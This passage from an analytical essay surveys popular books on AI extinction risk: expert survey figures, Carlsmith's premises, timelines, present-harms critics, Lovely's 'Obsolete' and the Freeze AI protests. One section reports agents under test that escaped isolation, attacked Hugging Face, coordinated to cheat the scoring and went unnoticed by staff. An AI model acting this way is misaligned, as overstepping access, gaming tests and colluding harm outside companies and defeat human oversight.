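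Bensinger and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, disagreed about MacAskill's review. Bensinger complained that it had hidden how much MacAskill agreed with MIRI. MacAskill later accepted part of this criticism and said he was happy to call the current situation crazy. Bensinger said that whether the risk is 20 to 50% or much higher matters overwhelmingly less to MIRI than its main concerns, including that governments should get involved and monitor computing power, and that a halt might be needed at some point. Shlegeris answered that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to build the book around the much stronger claim that everyone will almost certainly die, which he and MacAskill think they fail to justify, so reviewers were entitled to respond to it. It is odd to put that claim on the cover if the exact risk matters so little to MIRI, but Yudkowsky and Soares do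 believe it.

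## Probabilities, forecasts and examples that go out of date

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that advanced AI is almost certain to cause human extinction. McKee writes of a "10 percent chance" in a chapter called "Artificial Superintelligence Is A Risk To Humanity", according to a review in The Charlatan. The reviewer asks whether the benefits of AI are worth that chance, but doesn't say which survey or people the estimate came from.

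### Where the 10% comes from

The probable source is the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. The results came out 15 months before McKee's book. Between June and August 2022, the organisers contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, in 2021. They received 738 replies, some incomplete, a response rate of 17%.

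Most of these people never saw the question that produced the 10%. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of questions, and only 162 people answered that one. Another 149 answered a slightly different question, and their median (the middle answer when all are put in order) was 5%.

| What might cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 2022 median | 2022 answers | 2023 median | 2023 answers |
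|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 149 | 5% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 162 | 10% | 661 |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | Not asked | – | 5% | 655 |

Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be the more probable, just as dying in a car crash on a motorway can't be more likely than dying in a car crash. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, a post about the results, calls the higher figure for loss of control "weirdly more".

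AI Impacts suggested that the gap might be due to chance, since different people answered the two questions, or that people may find a specific story more believable than a vague one. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found, for example, that people thought a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake was more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the next survey, which 2,778 researchers took in October 2023. The medians were again 5% and 10%, with four to nine times as many answers as before, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The wording probably does raise people's estimates, but by less than the medians suggest, because people like round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. The 2023 averages were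 closer together, at 16.2% and 19.4%.

The Charlatan's sentence mentions only extinction, but the survey question behind its "10 percent" also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose their power. The single figure also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. On a related question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, 25% of respondents in 2022 gave an extremely bad outcome no chance, and 48% gave it at least 10%.

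Some critics object to the question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that its framing promotes the idea of an AI apocalypse. Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that framing changed college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI by a factor of nearly a million. People gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway, but nobody has shown that they are good at forecasting.

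Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defends it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She thinks people underestimate how robust it is because they misunderstand the method. She may well be right about the method, but even a perfect sample of researchers would be guessing about something that has never happened.

### The latest survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in any of six leading conferences and journals in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

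By the end of 2024, the median answer to the general question, about future AI advances, had risen from 5% to 10%, and the average was 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. In 2022, only the question about loss of control had a median of 10%, so McKee's number fits researchers' opinions better now than when he published it.

The survey answers were already 21 months old when they were published. The organisers also think the sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences.

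The same researchers disagreed on what to do. Asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. More of them were seriously concerned about false information, such as deepfakes (83%), than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46%). Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. These findings are compatible, because someone can believe in a 10% chance of catastrophe in the distant future and still worry more about next year's election.

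Anyone who checks the 10% by asking a chatbot will probably get the same figure. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. He warns that their answers aren't independent judgements, because the models probably echo their training data, including published polls of experts.

Individual estimates, which people in the field call their "p(doom)" (probability of doom), are even harder to compare. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Comparing two people's figures therefore may not show whether they agree.

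### An estimate with its working shown

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reached his estimate differently in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first made public in 2021. He breaks the argument into six premises and gives each a probability. Each probability assumes the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all six premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Chance that this and all earlier premises are true |
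|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways than to build a flawed version that people still want to use | 40% | 20.8% |
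| 4. Some of the AI in use does seek power in unintended ways, and does enormous damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. Unlike the general survey question, his estimate has a deadline, and it covers only AI that seeks power for itself, not people who use AI to do harm. He says there are many other reasons to worry about AI.

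Two people can use the table to find where they disagree. If one thinks alignment will turn out to be easy and lowers the third premise to 10%, their total falls to 1.3%. If the other thinks recent progress has made the first premise certain, their total rises to 7.9%. They can then argue about alignment or about progress, and look for evidence on each. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) takes this approach, turning Carlsmith's premises into narrower claims, for instance that some AI systems will know whether they are still in training. If the two people had only a single overall estimate of 10%, they could say only that it seemed too high or too low.

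The individual probabilities are still guesses, though, and multiplying them doesn't make them any more reliable.

### Do many steps make the answer too low?

Almost any outcome looks unlikely if someone divides it into enough steps. Ten steps with an 80% chance each have only an 11% chance of all coming true. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People rarely assign 99%, even to a step that is nearly certain, so each extra step lowers the total. They also tend to judge each step independently of the others. Carlsmith's fifth premise, for example, assumes a world where AI has already done enormous damage and people have failed to prevent it, which makes further failure much easier to believe. The list of steps may also leave out other routes to the same disaster.

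Pessimists can use the same method in the other direction, to make disaster look likely. Suppose survival requires five things, such as a solution to alignment and its adoption by every company, and each has a 70% chance. Multiplying the five chances gives a 17% chance of survival.

The objection gives readers a reason to check the 5% estimate with fewer steps, though it doesn't prove that the estimate is too low. Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises together imply about a 10% chance that such AI permanently disempowers nearly everyone, if people can build it and have strong incentives to use it. A reader who would have guessed 30% has to change either that guess or the probability of at least one of the three premises.

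Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. Moderate changes to the probabilities of his premises can produce an increase like that. Raising the first and second to 90% and the third to 55% brings the total to 11%.

### Three books and their dates

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reports when experts expect human-level AI, using a poll that he ran with Vincent Müller and later published in full as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). The median estimate was an even chance around 2040 to 2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. Bostrom thought the experts gave too little probability to a late arrival.

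McKee says that nobody knows how soon the danger will come, and treats this as a reason to hurry. Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know what will happen but not when, much as a mechanic can be sure that a worn tyre will burst without knowing when. Because they give no date, they can't be proved wrong by a year passing without disaster. But a reader with limited time and money needs some idea of when, and their book offers little help.

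Bostrom's dates match recent forecasts less closely than they appear to, because the polls use the same term for different things. In the AI Impacts surveys, the year by which researchers gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. After a decade of rapid progress, the latest date is about the same as the one Bostrom's experts gave. But Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that can do most jobs as well as a typical person, while AI Impacts asks about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is much more demanding.

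Wording affects dates even more than it affects probabilities. In the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers gave even odds that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply within 45 years. When asked about every *occupation*, researchers answered 122 years. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. In the 2024 survey the dates were 2042 and 2098. A writer could quote either date accurately, but the two would give readers very different impressions of how urgent the problem is.

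### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, changed its mind twice in the time a publisher might take to bring out a book. The group published a widely read scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025.

| Date of forecast | What the group expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | In the scenario, AI automates coding in 2027, and superintelligence follows later that year |
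| December 2025 | The group's new model has automated coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the milestones differ, but the changes of direction are clear. In December, Kokotajlo said that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that the group's forecasts were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Three months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI agents had improved at coding faster than they expected.

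The November change followed a report by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. Four of its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) note that METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it attributes perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI itself. They calculate that AI's contribution is five months ahead of where their 2027 scenario put it.

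Outsiders can't check most of this. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the report, saying the evidence would help competitors. One sceptic complained that the report was "missing too much". Even Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, said the debate urgently needs far more concrete evidence.

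Other forecasters who read the same report disagree about the timing. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Mother Jones calls Christiano's six-month warning an outlier even among people who fear extinction. It adds that this group is small and that Cotra and Christiano are married. Their agreement therefore counts for less than two independent opinions would, much as with the authors around Bostrom.

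Forecasters outside this circle expect much slower progress. The researchers who chose 2042 have seen nothing from 2025 or 2026 that could change their answers. Portfolio reports that in another long-running survey, the typical expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

Forecasts of faster AI progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd says he underestimated it too, although critics had accused him of believing company hype.

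This is good evidence against assuming that progress will be slow because experts expect it to be. It is weaker evidence for 2027, because 18 months of progress on measurable tasks may not show how hard it will be to automate the last part of a researcher's job. A sensible reader might plan for very fast progress without basing all their plans on it.

### Examples the machines have outgrown

Many older warnings feature a machine that takes its orders too literally. In 2022, AI Impacts asked researchers about Stuart Russell's version, in which the machine's owner, like King Midas, gets "exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Fifty-eight percent of them considered this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

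Someone who uses a chatbot every day may find such stories dated. If you ask a chatbot how to stop the noise from next door, it will suggest talking to the neighbours, not burning down their house. McCluskey complains that today's AI could cope with McKee's robot surgeon example, and the same complaint applies to many older examples.

The underlying problem is that a system may understand an order and still pursue something else, which is harder to illustrate with a fairy tale. A writer who keeps using the Midas story may lose readers who know from experience that chatbots don't take requests so literally.

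### The attack on Hugging Face

Other warnings have become easier to believe. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agents escaped their isolated system and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Their findings appear in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report from SMARTmania. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

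The staff running the test didn't know about the break-in at the time, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Other developers soon reported similar incidents. The article links the attack to renewed interest in the case Yudkowsky and Soares make, after about two years in which people who predict disaster had seemed to be losing the argument.

The attack resembles the boat-racing program that collected points instead of finishing the race. In both cases, a system pursued its score in a way its developers didn't want, but the attack harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. The attack also weakens Gary Marcus's 2013 reply to Barrat, that AI at the time didn't gather resources. The agents obtained access that nobody had given them because it helped them do something else, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. They also worked together, so we can't assume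 that a large number of AI systems would make the world safer by keeping one another in check.

The test may also have made this behaviour more likely, because OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task. We can't tell from one incident how often agents would do this during ordinary work. These accounts also don't describe agents that resisted being switched off, which is the other half of the claim that Marcus questioned.

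The incident gives little support to Yudkowsky and Soares's more extreme claims. A desire for a high score is easy to trace to training and isn't especially alien. People survived the failure, investigated it and published what they found, which is the kind of learning Collier expects if progress is gradual. But people can learn from early failures only if they notice them, and OpenAI's staff missed this one while it was happening.

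In Carlsmith's terms, the attack is a small example of unintended power-seeking, but it caused far less damage than the threshold in his fourth premise, around a trillion dollars. It is most relevant to the third premise, since a leading company evidently found it hard to build capable agents that stay within their limits. A reader who raises that premise from 40% to 60% because of the attack, and leaves the others unchanged, gets a total of 7.7% instead of 5.1%.

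## Popular books about present harms, and an attempt to join the two cases

Several popular authors think it is a mistake to discuss extinction estimates at all. Their books are for the same general readers as McKee's or Yudkowsky and Soares's, but cover *present harms*, the damage AI already does, such as to jobs, privacy or fair treatment.

In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attack AI that doesn't work as its sellers claim, especially software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in *The AI Con* (2025) and treat "AI" itself as a marketing term. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow published *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* in June 2026. *Who benefits from AI?*, in The Indian Express, explains that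 Doctorow calls a person assisted by a machine a centaur and a person who has to assist one a reverse centaur. He doesn't oppose the technology itself, and found one AI model, Whisper, "delightful".

These authors make four claims that are easy to confuse: companies exaggerate what AI can do, talk of extinction advertises their products, such talk draws attention away from present harms, and companies, not machines, hold the power. A reader can accept any one and reject the rest.

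### Whether companies exaggerate what AI can do

Doctorow argues that a chatbot guesses the next word, and that more chips and data will make it better at guessing but won't make it superintelligent. He says that "no horse is going to foal a locomotive". Bender and Hanna also think chatbots produce text without understanding it.

The best evidence for this claim comes from workplaces. When a company replaces some of its staff with software, the remaining staff have to catch the software's mistakes, and they may get worse at doing so. Doctorow cites a study in which doctors who routinely used AI to help read colonoscopies lost much of their own skill.

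Some people who use AI for skilled work disagree. In *AI Is Too Consequential For Half-Baked Lefty Critiques*, Singal says he has written and edited long enough to tell good feedback from bad, and that Claude is "a pretty good editor". Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) begins with a software engineer who dreads being asked why he doesn't just give a problem to Claude, which usually solves in minutes what has stumped his team.

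These are anecdotes, but the July attack on Hugging Face is harder to dismiss. Even if the agents were only guessing words, that was enough to break into a company. Doctorow also contrasts a word-guessing program with a conscious being, but a program doesn't need to be conscious to do damage, as McKee's comparison with a virus illustrates.

The events of 2026 have badly weakened the claim that these systems can't do skilled work, but not other parts of the sceptics' case. A better chatbot doesn't make it possible to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, because that depends partly on things that haven't happened to him yet. AI companies may also be worth much less than investors think. ICWA's *Who serves whom?* (2026) puts private American investment in AI at roughly $286 billion in 2025, and notes that the companies are still losing money and increasingly borrow to build. A financial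 bubble wouldn't prove that the technology is useless, though, since the internet survived the dot-com crash.

The attack also does not prove that systems of this kind can become superintelligent. Doctorow could be right about the horse and the locomotive, but he is more certain than his evidence justifies.

### Whether extinction talk is advertising

A company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and investors may notice the claim of power more than the warning. Insights Magazine's *Centaurs or Idols?*, a review of Doctorow's book, says that founders warn of an existential crisis but refuse regulation, and that Doctorow sees the warnings as a roundabout way to promote products that don't live up to the hype. The technology journalist Brian Merchant calls this "doom marketing".

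Doctorow connects it with what he calls inevitabilism, the message that AI will transform every business and that anyone who holds out will be left behind. A manager who believes this will buy AI now, before it can do the job.

The history of the argument counts against this explanation. Good and Bostrom both warned of extinction long before ChatGPT, and neither had an AI product to sell. The explanation also fits employees less well than executives. *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (Merchant, 2026) describes Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September. Coxon said that nearly everyone at the leading companies believes there is a decent chance their systems could kill us all by the end of the decade. He also accused the companies of acting irresponsibly, which is unlikely to have been meant as advertising.

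In *Why smart people make weak arguments*, May accepts that we should discount hype from people who profit from it, but points out that critics have incentives too. AI threatens the livelihoods of many writers and artists, and he thinks this makes them less careful about which arguments against AI they accept.

If an executive talks about extinction to impress investors, he would do so whether or not the danger was real, so his statements aren't evidence either way. The danger may still be real, and while his motive is a good reason to ignore his p(doom), it isn't a reason to ignore arguments that don't depend on his word.

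The companies' behaviour might settle a question about motives, though more capable AI doesn't. Some leading figures in the industry have begun to call publicly for a slowdown, which fits badly with the complaint that the companies refuse all restrictions. A cynic can answer that such a call requires no sacrifice until somebody enforces a slowdown.

### Whether it draws attention from present harms

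Legislators have limited time, so the hours they spend on superintelligence leave fewer for the warehouse worker whose pace an algorithm sets, or the delivery driver who can't stop to use a bathroom. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that existential risk can distract people from present harms, and Doctorow calls catastrophic risk "at best a distraction".

Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in experiments and found that reading about extinction didn't make people less worried about present harms.

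Merchant tells people who ask that AI is not going to kill us all, but he suggests that the fear may help the movement against the AI companies, partly because people now know more about how those companies behave. After Coxon's resignation, people who seldom talk about AI asked him about it, and he used the opportunity to tell them about surveillance and automation. The fear drew their attention to present harms rather than distracting from them, though that may require someone like Merchant to answer their questions.

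The claim is stronger for laws, because a parliament might pass only one AI bill in several years. If that bill covers only extreme risks, it won't help the warehouse worker.

Some harms belong on both lists because they already exist and will grow as AI improves. In *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, McKenzie gives the example of FinCEN, the American agency that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. It receives about 4 million reports a year, and people read almost none of them. Until now, the cost of reading the reports has protected nearly everyone in the database. AI that can read them all cheaply removes that protection, even if it always follows orders.

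### Whether the power lies with companies

According to ICWA, Doctorow considers "the power relationships of the people who use the device" more important than its technical characteristics. Merchant makes a similar point about AI that has hacked companies or drawn up lists of people to kill. He says people "programmed, calibrated, and directed" it to do so, and that the danger therefore comes from the people and corporations who profit from it.

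The historian Jill Lepore supports this claim with a much longer history in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026). She told Chris Hedges that the book isn't specifically about AI. It traces the fantasy of government by machine, including a 1930s movement called Technocracy, which wanted scientists and engineers to replace politicians and gave people numbers instead of names. Today, she says, a few men who run huge corporations want to replace liberal democracies with their own rule. But according to *The sci-fi fantasy behind the Artificial State* in The Indian Express, she believes people can still take this "artificial state" apart. Her argument doesn't depend on whether AI could cause extinction.

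Merchant's explanation doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack very well. OpenAI is clearly responsible for failing to contain its agents, but nobody directed them to attack Hugging Face. A company can have enormous power over other people and still control its own product poorly.

More capable AI weakens the claim that machines don't matter, but not the claim about corporate power, which it perhaps strengthens by making the companies' products worth more. Someone who accepts the claim about corporate power and also thinks AI is becoming more capable has reason to worry about both the companies and the machines, as Garrison Lovely does.

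### Lovely's joined argument

*Obsolete*, by Lovely, a freelance journalist in Brooklyn, came out on 29 September 2026. In *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*, Lovely says he wanted to bring everyone up to date on AI and its risks, "especially skeptics and lefties", and also to interest insiders. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* complains that the left has convinced itself that AI is something to hate, mock and ignore all at once.

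Lovely begins with work. He thinks the term AGI misleads people because it makes them picture a new kind of mind, when they should picture a machine that produces labour. A tractor replaced many farm workers but still needed a driver, whereas a machine that produces labour would replace the driver too. He notes that OpenAI defines AGI as a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", and he calls the attempt to build it the Obsoleting Project.

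This is a clever place to start because a reader can object to the companies' stated aim without believing in superintelligence or even expecting the companies to succeed.

Lovely then asks what happens if they do. He expects dystopia if the machines obey and doom if they don't. If they obey, their owners no longer need workers. Those workers would lose their wages and also much of their power, since strikes work by withholding labor that employers need. If the machines don't obey, the off-switch argument applies again, and the result could be extinction.

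Corporate power connects the two outcomes. In 2024 Lovely had already answered the common suggestion to "just unplug it" in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*. He wrote that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and that it might be easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange. On this account, the AI's owners will resist shutting it down, so the AI may not have to prevent this itself.

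Lovely also thinks that researchers define the alignment problem too narrowly. His "Alignment Polycrisis" has four layers:

- Technical: machines have to do what people want.
- Normative: people have to want the right things.
- Economic: without regulation, companies will do only as much alignment as helps them compete.
- Geopolitical: fear of foreign rivals pushes countries into a race that makes everyone less safe.

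Alignment researchers work mainly on the first layer. If they succeeded completely, we would have obedient machines, but the companies would still be racing to replace everybody with them.

### Why he concludes that development must stop

At first Lovely looked for moderate proposals that wouldn't get him "written off as naive", such as building a pause button. He decided that trying to be taken seriously had kept him from being serious. After listing everything that could go wrong once machines can fully replace human labour, he saw stopping as the only answer that adequately avoids all of it.

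He doesn't want to abolish AI. He thinks that deep learning is incredible but that the wrong people are applying it to the wrong things for the wrong reasons. *What the AI Tribes Get Wrong*, by Pritchard and Lovely, introduces a movement for "AI reform", meant to offer more than the technical fixes of AI safety or the sceptics' blanket dismissal.

The weak point in Lovely's argument is that his two outcomes call for different remedies. If machines take the jobs and obey their owners, a government could tax the owners and share out the money, and people might be better off than before. To rule this out, Lovely has to show that people without economic power couldn't keep the payments coming. That is plausible, but it depends on politics and could well vary between countries. Extinction has no such remedy, so the case for a complete stop depends heavily on loss of control, the part his sceptical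 readers are least likely to accept. A reader who accepts only the part about jobs has a good argument for strong regulation.

Doctorow would prefer the bubble to burst, a remedy also named in Salon's interview with him, *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026). He hopes the crash will leave behind small, open models that people run on their own computers. Lovely can't rely on a crash, because companies could start again afterward.

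### What he takes from the Nuclear Freeze

Lovely had to convince himself that stopping was possible. Growing public concern about AI helped persuade him, as did the Nuclear Freeze, an American mass movement of the 1980s.

*Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026), an article adapted from the book, recounts how Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at MIT, published a four-page call in 1980 for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Earlier campaigns had opposed individual weapons with technical arguments, or had asked one side to disarm alone. Forsberg's demand was simple and applied to both sides.

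Activists put the idea on the ballot in three Massachusetts districts, and 59% of voters approved it, including in places that Ronald Reagan carried. In 1982 about a million people marched to Central Park in New York. The movement attracted retired admirals, trade unions and Catholic bishops, and polls showed support of 70% or more.

It also had its own introductory works on extinction. Jonathan Schell's book *The Fate of the Earth* appeared in 1982, and about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, in 1983. In a Gallup poll days later, 24% of people named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, nearly four times the July figure. Reagan saw the film before it aired and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed".

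Lovely's three main lessons are to make one clear demand, apply it to both rivals, and recruit well beyond the left. He thinks campaigners on AI have relied too much on complicated proposals and private influence. There are signs of the broad support he wants. For instance, in *The Left Is Right About AI*, published in a conservative magazine, Day (2026) writes that Americans shouldn't let polarisation stop them from thinking carefully about AI.

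The Freeze campaign did not achieve a freeze. Every major Democratic candidate endorsed one in 1984, the issue became partisan, and Reagan won 49 states. Lovely argues that public pressure nevertheless pushed Reagan towards arms control and gave Mikhail Gorbachev the political room to negotiate. Both countries eventually cut their arsenals by more than 80%, far more than the campaign had asked for, though Gorbachev had other reasons to negotiate, including a failing economy. This history is good evidence that a mass movement can change what leaders are willing to consider, but weaker evidence that one can halt a technology, particularly one that earns money and has hundreds of millions of users, unlike warheads.

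Critics of a halt draw different lessons from nuclear history. In Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a former nuclear war planner says that America must not freeze development "while China scales". He would instead negotiate bans on particular uses, such as letting AI authorise a strategic attack. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* notes that five recognised states had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was ratified, and that four more countries have acquired them since.

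The Free Beacon's example concerns the spread of weapons to new countries, whereas the Freeze concerned two countries that already had thousands of them. The example still counts against a halt that many countries would have to keep. Townhall's objection is strongest against one country stopping alone, which Forsberg took care not to propose.

### How reviewers received it

Lovely's own website and newsletter relay most of the published praise for *Obsolete*, so it is a favourable selection. *Obsolete is a Financial Times Best Economics Book of 2026!* (Lovely, 2026) reproduces the newspaper's notice, which says the book at least challenges our complacency about the risks. Lovely also quotes Publishers Weekly, which found the book disquieting, and Marina Bolotnikova of Vox, who thinks he "transcends the warring tribes". Jacobin's reviewer, Christopher Webb, calls the book's account of the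 debate illuminating and credits it with "some sensible ideas". He also notes that Lovely looks at obsolescence from above, as a problem of political economy, while other recent books start with the workers.

Praise from both the socialist magazine Jacobin and the populist-right magazine Compact suggests that the argument can appeal to both left and right. The endorsements are less informative because many come from people who already agree, including Max Tegmark and the head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Lovely is open about his own position and says he changed his mind several times as he reached it through reporting. None of this shows how many sceptics the book has persuaded, although he quotes one sceptical friend who said it "did a great job balancing the lines".

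The Hoover Institution criticised the book before publication, presenting Lovely and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as prophets on opposite sides of a misleading choice between humans and machines. It insisted that people are "still driving the story". Lovely would presumably agree with that, since his plan depends on people being able to stop.

### Irreplaceable and the walkout

Lovely recommends Irreplaceable, a campaign group founded by veterans of the climate movement, to readers who want to act. He sits on its nonprofit board and is giving it his share of the book's royalties, so he doesn't profit from sales but isn't a neutral judge of the campaign.

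Irreplaceable organised a national walkout to "Freeze AI" on 20 October 2026, three weeks after publication. UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, which relays a report by France 24, says protests took place in more than 50 cities. These reports don't give the number of protesters, so the walkout is hard to compare with the march to Central Park.

The protesters had very different reasons for attending. WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* describes students whose main concern was AI surveillance, and one who objected to AI rejecting job applicants before any recruiter saw them. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reports that the organiser at the Colorado School of Mines talked about the climate, cheating and computer engineers who can't find work. In Boston, the head of a teachers' union wanted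 "Schools, not screens", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026). The organisers' demands included safety, but the protesters hardly mentioned extinction to local reporters.

This is roughly the coalition Lovely hoped for, and it suggests that a campaign linked to existential risk can bring present harms into the news. But many supporters could get what they want without stopping the development of superintelligence. A law on hiring software would satisfy some of them. The organiser in Denver wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres, and companies could respond to both by building elsewhere.

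The national demand differs from Lovely's conclusion too. WTXL reports that organisers wanted a pause until the public has more say, a share of the economic benefits and stronger safety protections, so development could resume if those three conditions were met. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) describes the demand as a national freeze. Forsberg had asked both superpowers to stop together, and the objection about China applies much more strongly to a freeze in one country alone.

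Organisers in Boston said they wanted more than a one-day protest. The Freeze took about two years to get from Forsberg's four-page proposal to the Central Park rally, so a single day in October is too little to judge their campaign by.

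## How the books are sold, given away and recommended

Lovely asked people to order *Obsolete* months before it came out. Soares had made the same request for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in May 2025, in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*. MIRI planned an advertising campaign with professional publicists and tested the text on focus groups of people who knew nothing about the subject. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* describes the book and its publicity as something the institute had never tried before.

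### Why early orders count for more

A preorder counts as a sale in the week the book comes out, so several months of orders count toward the bestseller lists at once. *The New York Times* counts sales from Sunday to Saturday, according to an *Esquire* article quoted by beSpacific. Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out on a Tuesday, so its first week included only five days of ordinary sales, plus a summer of preorders.

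Soares relayed the publishers' estimate that 10,000 preorders would give the book a good chance of making the list, and that 20,000 would be a big deal. Spread over the 18 weeks between his request and publication, 10,000 orders come to about 560 a week, far too few for a bestseller. In early October 2025, the 25th book on Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025), a ranking of new titles, sold 3,735 copies in a week.

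A shortage of copies can have the same effect. Drop Site News told supporters of *If I Must Die*, by the Palestinian poet Refaat Alareer, that the book had sold more than 20,000 copies when only 7,500 existed. The other 12,500 would ship in January, and Drop Site News expected them to be more than enough to get the book onto the bestseller list if they all shipped in the same week.

Early orders also influence how many copies the publisher prints, and therefore how many shops can display. Soares said orders were especially valuable before the first two printings, in mid-June and mid-July. Supporters of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) also worried about supply, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had run low at its launch and some buyers had to wait.

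MIRI's supporters also heard that American preorders counted most. The New York Times bases its rankings on confidential sales reports from shops across the United States. Orders from Germany and Britain may have helped the book in those countries but probably did not affect its American ranking.

### Why a large order may not count

If a bestseller list depends on one week's sales, authors can try to get on it by buying thousands of copies themselves. Laura McGrath, who teaches the history of bestsellers at Temple University, told Horowitz-Ghazi (2026), in *Here's how the NYT crafts bestseller lists*, that politicians can ask their political action committees to buy copies, ministers can ask their megachurches, and business authors can hire a firm to do it. In 1995 it came out that such a firm had been used to get *The Discipline of Market Leaders* on the list.

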